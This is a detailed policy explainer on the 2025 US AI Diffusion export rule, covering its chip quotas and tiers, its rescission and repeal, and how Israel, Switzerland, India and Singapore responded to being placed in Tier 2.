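# Objections from Israel, Switzerland, India, Singapore and the Gulf States to the US AI Diffusion Rule

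## What did the AI Diffusion rule impose on these countries, and what became of it?

The AI Diffusion rule was a United States export regulation that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, announced it on 13 January 2025, in the last full week of the Biden administration. The full text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), appeared two days later. The rule covered the chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, that companies use in data centers to train and run AI models. Eighteen close partners of the United States could have gone on buying them with little more than paperwork. Israel, Switzerland, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were not among those partners, and each faced a quota.

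The quotas never took effect because the Trump administration gave up enforcement in May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026. The details still matter because the same quota was a new restriction for some of the six governments and closer to a published set of terms for others.

### The three tiers

Earlier American chip controls were aimed mainly at China. The AI Diffusion rule instead required a license to send an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement country by country. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the resulting three tiers of countries.

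Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Canada; twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland); and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, for which BIS would normally refuse a license. Tier 2 was every other country. The rule split the European Union between Tiers 1 and 2. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for the European digital industry, complained of an "inconsistent approach" that left Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Portugal in Tier 2 alongside Switzerland.

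The rule exempted orders shipped to Tier 1 countries from licensing only if the buyer and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in Tier 1. A Swiss bank with a data center in Frankfurt would therefore have needed a license for a large order, while a German bank in the same city would not.

In the rule's preamble, BIS justified these controls by citing US intelligence assessments that the most capable AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes two aims that follow from these concerns: to keep adversaries from obtaining the inputs for advanced AI, and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. Chips sold to a third country can end up in China through smuggling or resale, known as diversion, so controls on China alone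 do not keep all chips out. The warmest support for the rule came from Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which called the framework essential to competing with China and curbing chip smuggling, and asked the new administration to strengthen it. Anthropic is an American AI developer, and the rule would not have restricted its access to chips in the United States.

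These aims do not fit the six countries equally well. Diversion is a natural worry about a trading hub such as Singapore or the Emirates, but it explains much less about why Switzerland ranked below Spain. The US could want to keep the largest clusters at home or with allies without suspecting the buyer, and that aim probably better explains why the Tier 2 list was so long.

### Buying chips in Tier 2

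The rule counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, rather than by number or price. Suppose an Indian cloud company with no special status wanted to buy Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

An order of 1,500 H100s would have needed no license, because a low-volume exception let any buyer outside Tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s. Under the regulatory text from BIS (2025), the allowance belonged to the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries could not each claim one. The chips had to go directly to the buyer, which had to certify that it was still under the limit.

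An Indian order for 10,000 H100s would have required a license. BIS would have presumed approval until India as a whole reached its country cap of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, or five orders of that size. After that, its policy was to deny applications. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on it, which would have made it hard to reserve quota for later.

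The cap was a cumulative total for 2025 through 2027. Under the rule's text it did not renew each year, although some press reports called it annual. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count against it. Chips imported under the low-volume exception did not count either, because BIS counted only licensed chips.

India's government could then have raised the cap by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s, through a government-to-government arrangement in which it gave Washington assurances. The regulatory text does not specify what those assurances had to contain, and it lists nothing under its heading for countries that had given them.

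The rule offered more to individual companies that became national validated end-users (NVEUs). Each NVEU could import chips into one named country without a license for each order, up to its own ceiling. That ceiling rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to about 1,583 million by the end of that year and 5,064 million in 2027. The last figure is about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the cap for an entire country. BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that these chips would not count against the country cap.

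So a Tier 2 country could in principle have hosted a great deal of computing power, but the conditions were demanding. An NVEU had to meet US federal security standards for its data centers, report to BIS twice a year on its chips and customers, and show that it no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips or on telecommunications equipment that the US government had blacklisted. The guidelines also made a company from a Tier 2 country eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke the status if either side withdrew. Another passage of the same text is looser, and says only that BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government. On the stricter reading, an Indian or Emirati firm's expansion plans depended on its government reaching and keeping an arrangement with the United States.

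The remaining route was to let a foreign company own the chips. A universal validated end-user (UVEU) had to be headquartered in Tier 1. It could build data centers in Tier 1 and Tier 2 with no absolute limit, but could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. American UVEUs also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed the equivalent of 70,000 in India, more than all the Indian buyers without special status could have imported under the basic cap in three years.

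Besides restricting chips, the rule required a license to export the weights (the learned parameters) of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold was about twice what the most advanced models of the time had used, according to Perkins Coie. BIS would deny these licenses by default for companies from outside Tier 1. Validated end-users could run AI models for customers in Tier 2, but they needed BIS's permission to train a model above that threshold there.

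### The cap in chips

Published conversions of the cap differ, mostly because TPP is an awkward unit. It is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. The cap of 790,000,000 TPP therefore equals about 49,900 H100s.

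The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 (4,500 × 8). Each graphics processor in a GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000 (15,000 × 4).

| Allowance | Million TPP | H100 | B200 | GB300 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 | 49,900 | 21,900 | 13,200 |
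| Country cap, doubled | 1,580 | 99,800 | 43,900 | 26,300 |
| One NVEU in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 | 140,700 | 84,400 |

The table gives the country cap as 13,200 processors, which is 6,600 GB300 modules because each module holds two. Calculating from the GB300's 8-bit speed instead gives nearly 20,000 processors. The GB300's score is high because of its 4-bit speed, so a buyer who meant to train models at higher precision would have used up quota on speed it wouldn't use.

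### Who already needed a license

The six countries were in different positions when the cap was imposed. In October 2023 BIS had extended its chip controls beyond China to more destinations, effective that November. The 2025 text keeps the same formula for a less powerful class of chips, requiring a license for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they are also in A:5 or A:6. The D groups list countries that raise some concern, which for D:4 is missile technology, and the two A groups list partners.

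At the start of 2025, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were in Country Group D:4 and in neither of the partner groups, A:5 and A:6, so their buyers already needed US licenses to import H100s. Israel was also in D:4 but was exempt because it was in A:6 too. Singapore was in A:6, and India and Switzerland were in A:5. Buyers in those four countries could generally import H100s without a license. The main exception was companies with a Chinese parent, which needed a license wherever they were.

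For Israel, Switzerland, India and Singapore, the rule added a new burden on everything above the low-volume exception. The two Gulf states lost less. They had already been waiting on discretionary US approvals for over a year, and the rule offered them a presumption of approval up to a known figure and a stated way to exceed it. Still, a cap of 50,000 H100s was very small compared with what they wanted to build.

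### From announcement to repeal

BIS took public comments until 15 May 2025. The Federal Register entry from BIS (2025) showed 67 comments in docket BIS-2025-0001 that month but does not name the senders, so it is unclear whether any of the six governments filed. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) came from the American chip industry, and Anthropic is also a private party. Even if none of the governments filed, that would prove little, since a government with an embassy in Washington has other ways to complain.

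On 13 May 2025, before the comment period had closed, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and later issue a replacement (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, who ran the bureau, told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS objected to the burdens on American companies and said the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations with "dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status."

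But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, and the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. The administration withdrew a draft replacement on 13 March 2026. On 12 May, in response to a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule. Commerce should therefore have submitted it to Congress before it could take effect. Lawyers differed over how much this mattered. Pillsbury (2026) advised that the AI Diffusion rule "remains legally in effect" and that exporters should weigh the risk of liability, given a five-year limitation period. Holland & Knight (2026) thought the decision would probably have limited practical effect, since the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything. BIS's later statement that it had never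 enforced the rule better supports Holland & Knight's view.

The confusion extended to one control that BIS wanted to keep. The 2025 text had moved the older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into the same paragraph as the new worldwide one, and exporters began to ask whether the older one had lapsed too. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, BIS said that it had not. A license was still required for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, including a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) noted that the informal rescission had also left the other older regulations in place.

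BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which removed the worldwide license requirement and the country caps. The new rule is chiefly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power that they cannot import. It requires a license for chips going to any data center, in any country, that supplies such companies with a significant volume of computing power, defined as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the old rule's exception for chip manufacturing remains in force, as does the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that rely on US technology.

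The November rule restored the 2023 destination groups, with additions. Israel, Switzerland and India again had no general license requirement, as before January 2025. Saudi Arabia returned to needing licenses, while the UAE had won more favorable treatment in a separate rule in July. Singapore ended up worse off than before the Diffusion Rule. BIS listed it with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil as having a high risk of diversion, and chips going there now need a license unless the company receiving them has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS added that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or a lower export-control status.

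## How did Israel and Switzerland contest their place in Tier 2?

Israel and Switzerland objected mainly to being ranked below countries they considered their equals. Israel's prime minister asked for a waiver, which an American official ruled out for the time being. Switzerland asked Washington for its reasons and then hired a lobbying firm. By November 2026, the general repeal of the rule had restored the access both countries had before it.

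### Israel asks for a waiver

The first official Israeli response was mild and did not call the ranking unfair. On 14 January 2025, the day after the announcement, Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* reported the Economy Ministry's statement that it was working with industry and other parts of government on "legislative tools that will meet current US standards". The ministry implied that Israeli law had gaps and that filling them would improve the country's standing.

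Members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, were more alarmed. Within a month the subcommittee on artificial intelligence held an emergency session on the American limits and Israel's lag in AI. Its chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, warned that the ranking reflected "a lack of trust in our cyber mechanisms and security infrastructure", according to Calcalist's *Israel moves swiftly to acquire AI chips before Biden export limits*. She wanted the government to use the 120 days before the rule took effect to plan how Israel could move up. She also said Israel was in "Tier B and Tier D", which are not tiers of the rule. She probably meant BIS's older country groups, since Israel is in group D:4.

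Lieutenant Colonel Elad Dvir, who heads the Defense Ministry's AI branch, told the session that the ministry had started buying chips earlier than planned. "We are gradually losing our security independence," he said. He added that talks with the United States the year before had produced a joint declaration on AI but had not spared Israel the new limits. Buying early made sense because Israeli buyers could generally import H100s without a license until the compliance date in May. The early purchases are also better evidence of Israeli concern than most of the speeches, because the ministry was changing its procurement in the expectation that the rule would bind.

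Several speakers blamed the Israeli government more than the American one. The venture capitalist Michael Eisenberg complained of "government amateurism". Ariel Sobelman of the Institute for National Security Studies called it misguided to wait for a later US administration to lift the limits, and thought Israel should treat them as a wake-up call even if they were lifted. Uri Eliabayev, founder of the AI group MDLI, wanted Israel to oppose the rule actively. Ynet's *Left out of the future* argued most directly for equal treatment, saying it seemed odd to ration chips in a country where Nvidia and Intel both develop them. But it found Israel's weakness in AI more worrying than the American restrictions.

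On 7 February 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the matter in Washington with Howard Lutnick, then Donald Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. He asked for a waiver to exempt Israel, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver*. An American source said Lutnick discussed the request but promised nothing. A senior administration official said, "We can't start making exceptions right now because this is national security".

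Netanyahu was more hopeful the following Monday. "They plan doing it," he said of removing Israel from the restricted list, as quoted in Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, because the official ruled out exceptions only for the moment and Netanyahu gave no date, but the official's proved more accurate. Globes reported that the subject had not come up in Netanyahu's conversation with Trump. Three months later, Israel was still negotiating.

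### Technology reaching China

Israel was placed in Tier 2 reportedly because it had done too little to stop sensitive technology from reaching China. The United States had been asking since 2021 for an agreement on the subject, called Trusted Technology. Under the bargain, the two countries would set up a forum on strategic technology while Israel considered ways to prevent leaks. They signed a memorandum covering data security in research, export restrictions and investment monitoring. The next step required Israeli legislation, but the government fell before passing it, and the next government did not make the matter a priority.

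Farkash-Hacohen had overseen that process as science minister, so she was also defending her own unfinished project when she told the Knesset that the ranking showed a lack of trust in Israeli safeguards.

Globes reported this explanation as what "is believed", without naming an official who confirmed it. It fits the Economy Ministry's first statement and what Washington later asked for, but it explains Tier 2 as a whole less well. In May 2025, Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* said that what the middle-tier countries had in common was that they did not regulate exports to China. That cannot be right for Poland, which applies the same EU regulation on dual-use exports (goods with both civilian and military uses) as Germany does. Weak controls may well have counted against Israel even if BIS did not apply that test to every country.

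The same article set out two American demands in the talks then under way:

- Israel should extend its list of controlled exports to cover technology companies, to keep various products from reaching China. The existing list, by this account, covered only defense products and fintech services.
- The Finance Ministry should supervise foreign investment in civilian companies more strictly, especially investment from China.

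Israel was ready to compromise and reach an immediate agreement, Globes reported, and wanted a wider strategic partnership in return. But one senior source said that Washington was preoccupied with China and "not very open to talks with Israel on the matter". The Gulf states were a higher priority for Washington. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was mainly responsible for negotiating both tariffs and chip restrictions, so Israel was competing with about a hundred other countries for his attention. Israel's National Security Council used to run these contacts, but now the council, the Finance Ministry and the Economy Ministry each acted on their own initiative.

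Israel would have had to make considerable concessions in exchange for freer access to chips that most Israeli buyers could already import. Its technology companies depend largely on foreign customers and capital, and the US government wanted more control over both.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule that same week without waiting for Israel to agree. Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich praised the change, saying it would help maintain Israel's position as "a key economic partner", according to Israel National News.

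### How much would the quota have hurt Israel?

The rule placed little restriction on ordinary Israeli buyers. Most Israeli orders come from universities, research institutes, technology companies and health organizations, and are for fewer than the 1,700 chips that a buyer could import each year without a license. Yair Geva, who heads the technology practice at the law firm Herzog Fox & Neeman, made this point to Globes the day after the announcement. Axios also described the immediate effect on Israel as mostly reputational.

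The allowance measured computing power, so it covered fewer of the newer, more powerful chips. Globes listed among the projects at risk a supercomputer with 1,000 graphics processors that the Israel Innovation Authority was planning for universities and industry. If the authority had chosen H100s, it would have needed no license. A thousand B200s would have exceeded the annual allowance of about 750, so the authority would have had to spread the order over two years or apply for a license, which BIS would normally have granted. Either option would have been an administrative inconvenience but hardly a threat to the project.

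The rule posed a greater risk to large data centers. Sheinfeld, an Israeli engineering company, wanted to build an AI server farm. For orders above the small-order allowance, it would have had to compete for the national quota or become a national validated end-user. Under the stricter reading of the rule, the second option was unavailable until Israel's government reached an arrangement with Washington.

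American cloud companies could have built data centers in Israel under their own limits, but Globes expected those limits to discourage them, since they could place no more than 7% of their computing power in any one Tier 2 country. The 25% ceiling on computing power outside Tier 1 was probably a bigger obstacle, because for the largest companies 7% came to more than Israel's entire basic cap. Unlike a data center in Spain, which was in Tier 1, one in Israel would have used part of the 25% that the company also needed for India and the Gulf.

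Israeli ministries also worried that entrepreneurs would found their companies in unrestricted countries. The damage to Israel's reputation could do practical harm here, because a founder or a cloud company choosing a site for the next decade might care about the country's ranking even if every order it needed this year was exempt. The Defense Ministry's more immediate concern was having to explain to Washington what it would do with the processors. Globes wrote that special agreements between Israel and the United States could ease the effect on the ministry.

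### Switzerland asks for reasons

Swiss Economics Minister Guy Parmelin complained in late January 2025 that he could not tell why his country was in Tier 2. "We first need to understand the reasons for this," he told the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag*, as translated in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. "Are they security concerns? Is it to slow down development in Switzerland?" He criticized the classification's lack of transparency, according to the news pages of the Swiss retailer Digitec. He said the government was in contact with Washington to clarify the ranking and, if possible, avert the restrictions. He did not answer directly when asked whether the Americans had first listed Switzerland as a trusted country and then removed it.

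Israel's Economy Ministry had at least some idea of what the Americans wanted changed, while Parmelin was asking what the problem was.

He also argued that the restriction would damage American interests. He told Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* that limiting the supply of American chips to researchers at the federal institutes of technology would be "an own goal for the US", because their innovations matter to the United States. The newsletter described the institutes as dismayed. Marcel Salathé, who helps run the AI center at EPFL, the federal institute in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that planning for the next five years was impossible "if you don't even know if your orders will be realised."

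The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had less to worry about in the short term. Its Alps machine, unveiled the previous autumn, already had 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, none of which counted against the cap. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, the center's associate director, was concerned about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. The published quota ended in 2027, so the effect on that upgrade would have depended on what BIS did next. But each Grace Hopper contains an H100-class processor, so replacing Alps like for like would have taken more than a fifth of Switzerland's three-year cap.

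Rahul Sahgal, chief executive of the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce, warned that the limits could also reduce American investment in Switzerland, where many US companies run research centers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened offices in Zurich.

### The CH++ appeal

The most detailed public objection came from CH++, a non-profit association that promotes science and technology in Switzerland. In *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential*, CH++ called on Swiss politicians to negotiate with the United States. It calculated that the country cap amounted to about 16,500 chips a year, and that the 20 largest Swiss companies would take up 60% of that if each used 500, leaving the rest for start-ups, universities and everyone else.

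The arithmetic is correct, but all 20 companies could have bought their 500 H100s without using any of the quota. Each order is less than a third of what a company could have imported every year without a license, and BIS did not count such orders against the cap. CH++ made a stronger comparison with Elon Musk's planned cluster of a million processors, about 20 times what the basic cap allowed Switzerland over three years. The quota would have constrained a country that wanted to build at even a tenth of that scale.

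Two other claims in the Swiss debate were wrong. Swissinfo gave 16,500 chips as the total for all three years, which is only a third of the actual cap. CH++ wrote that almost all other European countries were in Tier 1, but only 12 were, including ten of the 27 EU members. Many European countries were in Tier 2 with Switzerland, although Germany, France and Italy were in Tier 1.

### Akin Gump and the tariff talks

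In April 2025 the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), the Swiss government's economic policy office, confirmed that it had hired the Washington law and lobbying firm Akin Gump. "The specialised American law firm is supporting Switzerland on the 'AI chips'," it told a news agency, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. Swiss newspapers had found the contract through disclosures that American law requires of lobbying firms. SECO would not describe the mandate further. The cost remained unclear, though World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland fights to keep access to AI chips* put it at half a million francs.

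By then Swiss officials were also dealing with a larger dispute, because Trump had just announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods. The newspapers reported that the Akin Gump contract also covered lobbying against tariffs. SECO's director, Helene Budliger Artieda, was in Washington that week for the second time in two weeks, preparing a trip by Parmelin and President Karin Keller-Sutter. SECO gave no details of her meetings or any progress, so it is unclear how much time she spent on chips.

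The American tariff on Swiss goods reached 39% in August 2025. On 14 November, the United States, Switzerland and Liechtenstein announced a framework for a trade agreement under which the United States would cut the rate to 15%, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reported. Switzerland set out its next steps under that framework on 29 June 2026 in the Swiss Federal Council's *Declaration by Switzerland* (2026), which covers the bodies that certify products, safety standards for passenger cars, approval of medical devices, and government procurement. The declaration is not legally binding and does not mention chips. Negotiations on a binding trade agreement were still under way, according to the Council's press release of the same day, *US tariffs* (2026).

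The June declaration contains no evidence that Switzerland regained its chip access through trade concessions. BIS had stopped enforcing the quota 13 months earlier, and in November 2026 it restored the rules under which neither Switzerland nor Israel faces a general license requirement.

### Israel and Pax Silica

Israel also joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. It was one of the seven countries that signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore.

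The Israeli press treated this as a major development. According to Calcalist's *From yellow list to gold club*, Israel had "won unrestricted access to the AI supply chain", and everything the AI industry needs could now pass between members "without export barriers or licensing restrictions". The article also wrongly listed the Netherlands and the UAE among the original signatories.

The declaration contains no such right. Its nearest passage, in the official text of the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), says the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not mention export licenses, quotas or exemptions. The signatories do recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technology, which points toward more control. Calcalist's story also doesn't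 fit the timing, because the Trump administration had stopped enforcing the Tier 2 restrictions seven months before Israel signed.

The United States and Israel then issued a bilateral statement on 16 January 2026 that announced joint work on AI, semiconductors, robotics, space and energy, and called for Israel to become a secure "Pax Silica node". The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (Jewish Virtual Library, 2026) again has no terms on chip exports, and it expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. It does emphasize protecting sensitive technologies, which was the substance of the old Trusted Technology process. In that sense, Israel obtained the wider partnership it had been seeking in May 2025. Neither the founding declaration nor the January statement records that Israel had extended its export list or tightened its investment screening in return.

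Pax Silica membership soon became less exclusive. The European Union joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. Switzerland was not a founder, and the EU's signature does not cover it. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supported the initiative but found "few tangible outcomes to date" after its June summit.

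On 15 November 2026 Israel signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, called the declaration "a major milestone" (*Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Israel National News, 2026). A central aim is to stop unauthorized transfers of sensitive technology. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no treaty-like obligations, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

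Signing the two declarations did not exempt a country from export controls. Four days later, BIS introduced a new license requirement for Singapore, which had also signed both.

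## What did India and Singapore fear for data-center investment?

India and Singapore stood to lose more from the rule's limits on American cloud companies than from the country cap. Those companies buy many of the advanced chips that go to both countries, and their purchases would not have counted against the cap. But the rule barred each company from placing more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. Neither government appears to have formally protested in public. Indian officials said they were assessing the rule and talking to Washington, while Singapore's ministers promised to help companies work within it.

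### The 7% limit

If Microsoft, Amazon and Google had each owned the equivalent of a million H100s, together they could have installed 210,000 (7%) in India, more than four times the basic cap. But the companies would have decided where to use their allowances. Under the 25% ceiling on computing power outside Tier 1, a company that placed 7% in each of three countries would have had 4% left for all the others. The Brookings commentary *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that the companies would favor big markets such as India and Brazil but still leave them short of chips.

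By that logic, Singapore had more reason to worry, since it is a small market beside Malaysia and Indonesia, which have more land and power. Second Minister for Trade and Industry Tan See Leng told parliament that most of the demand for advanced chips among companies in Singapore came from American cloud companies (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025).

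*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, ranked India as the second-hardest-hit country after Malaysia. India had about 3 gigawatts of planned data-center capacity. CSIS thought India's ties to American cloud companies gave it some protection, because those companies could build there without using the national quota. The amount of protection would have depended on each company's other plans. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to break the 7% limit because the company relied so heavily on that country.

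In Singapore, electricity may have been the tighter constraint. The government suspended new data centers in 2019, after projections that data centers could use 12% of the country's electricity by 2030. It later allowed new capacity in small amounts, including 300 megawatts that it pledged in 2024.

### Microsoft's objection

Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (27 February 2025) named India and Singapore, along with Israel, Switzerland, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, among the "American friends" that the rule had relegated to Tier 2. Microsoft's main complaint was that customers in these countries now worried they would be unable to buy enough computing capacity later, and might look for other suppliers. It asked the Trump administration to drop the numerical caps but keep the security standards for data centers.

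Microsoft had a commercial interest, which it stated openly. It runs data centers in these countries and planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. The changes it wanted would have let it build freely abroad without the caps, while the security standards remained a burden for smaller competitors. CSIS noted that many of the requirements were routine for large American cloud companies but harder for firms from Tier 2.

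Microsoft did not name any project in India or Singapore that it would cancel, or say how close it was to either limit. Its post is good evidence of what a large investor wanted, but weaker evidence that the rule would have reduced investment in the two countries.

### Would they have turned to Chinese suppliers?

Microsoft also warned that the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector", because countries that could not count on American chips would buy elsewhere. Brookings likewise expected the middle-tier countries to build supply chains outside American control, and named India among those able to invest heavily in doing so.

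China had few chips to export, which weakens this argument. CSIS put Huawei's AI chips one to two generations behind Nvidia's. It gave the Ascend 910B's speed as 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. It also cited a projection that China would produce 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would have 14.3 million chips, and more powerful ones, in the United States alone. Chinese buyers would probably have taken most of Huawei's output. Buying Huawei chips would also have hurt an Indian company's chances of becoming an NVEU, since it had to show that it did not depend on them.

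In the longer term, however, CSIS thought Tier 2 countries might develop less advanced chips of their own and build on freely available Chinese AI models. Neither step requires Huawei to export anything, so a shortage of Chinese chips is a good answer to Microsoft's warning only for the first few years.

When the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American export controls, as Bean wrote in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*. The warning had minimal impact in India, according to India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms*. This suggests that Indian companies were not close to switching to Huawei.

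### What Indian officials and companies said

Indian officials mostly spoke anonymously. On 16 January, PTI's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025) cited official sources as saying that India was evaluating the rule because it could affect the development of emerging technologies there. The commerce and IT ministries were conducting the evaluation, according to the Financial Express' *Govt looking at impact of US curbs on AI chip export* (2025). Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* repeated one official's remark to The Economic Times that the rule was "not an immediate crisis" but that India should raise it. The official planned to do so through the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, a US-India forum in which India's national security adviser led the Indian side.

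Abhishek Singh went further, saying on the record in an interview with Grover (*In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*) that India was in talks with the United States to ease the curbs. Singh was a senior IT ministry official and chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, the government program that gives researchers and start-ups subsidized computing power.

In July 2025 the opposition MP Asaduddin Owaisi asked whether the government had approached Washington about reclassifying or exempting India. Junior IT minister Jitin Prasada replied in a Hindi text from India's Ministry of Electronics and IT, *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* ("Effect of US restrictions on AI hardware exports", 2025). He gave the dates on which the United States had issued and canceled the rule and described India's AI strategy, but did not say whether India had asked for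 anything. Singh's interview is therefore better evidence of Indian lobbying than the ministry's formal answer, though the interview doesn't show what India offered or requested.

Indian industry complained more sharply. DIGITIMES reported that Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, warned that data centers needing several hundred thousand processors might be delayed or have to shrink, which would give global companies an advantage over Indian ones. According to India Seatrade News, he called the rule a double-edged sword and said industry had already made one representation to the IT ministry. In Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls*, Ajai Chowdhry, co-founder of the technology company HCL, said the rule brought back "the old licensing regime to haunt us again".

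### Would India have used up its quota?

Indian commentators disagreed about how soon India would reach the cap. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) describes a meeting that the think tank Carnegie India held in April with officials and companies from both countries. An executive from an American semiconductor firm predicted that India would soon exceed the cap, because demand was growing and roughly 17,000 newer chips would use up the quota. The executive added that the 7% limit could affect the plans of American cloud companies already established in India. A chip seller has an interest in a looser cap, but the 17,000 figure is reasonable, since it falls between the numbers of Nvidia B200s and GB300s that the quota would allow.

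Others thought the rule left India plenty of room. Grover (2025), in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*, an explainer for the Financial Express, thought the cap would not affect India because the government initially planned to provide only 10,000 processors. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000...*, written for the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila, pointed out that the separate NVEU ceiling for 2027 would have let a single Indian company build about three times the computing power of Colossus, the xAI supercomputer that they called the largest public AI cluster in the world.

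The government's own counts support the second view as far as public plans go:

| Date | Processors in the IndiaAI pool |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18,693 offered, of which 14,461 already installed |
| May 2025 | More than 34,000 |
| February 2026 | About 38,000, with 20,000 more announced |
| March 2026 | 38,231 |

The first row comes from *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a reply by India's Ministry of Electronics and IT, and the second from the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) reports that IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised the extra 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks". On 25 March, Prasada still gave parliament a figure of 38,231, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

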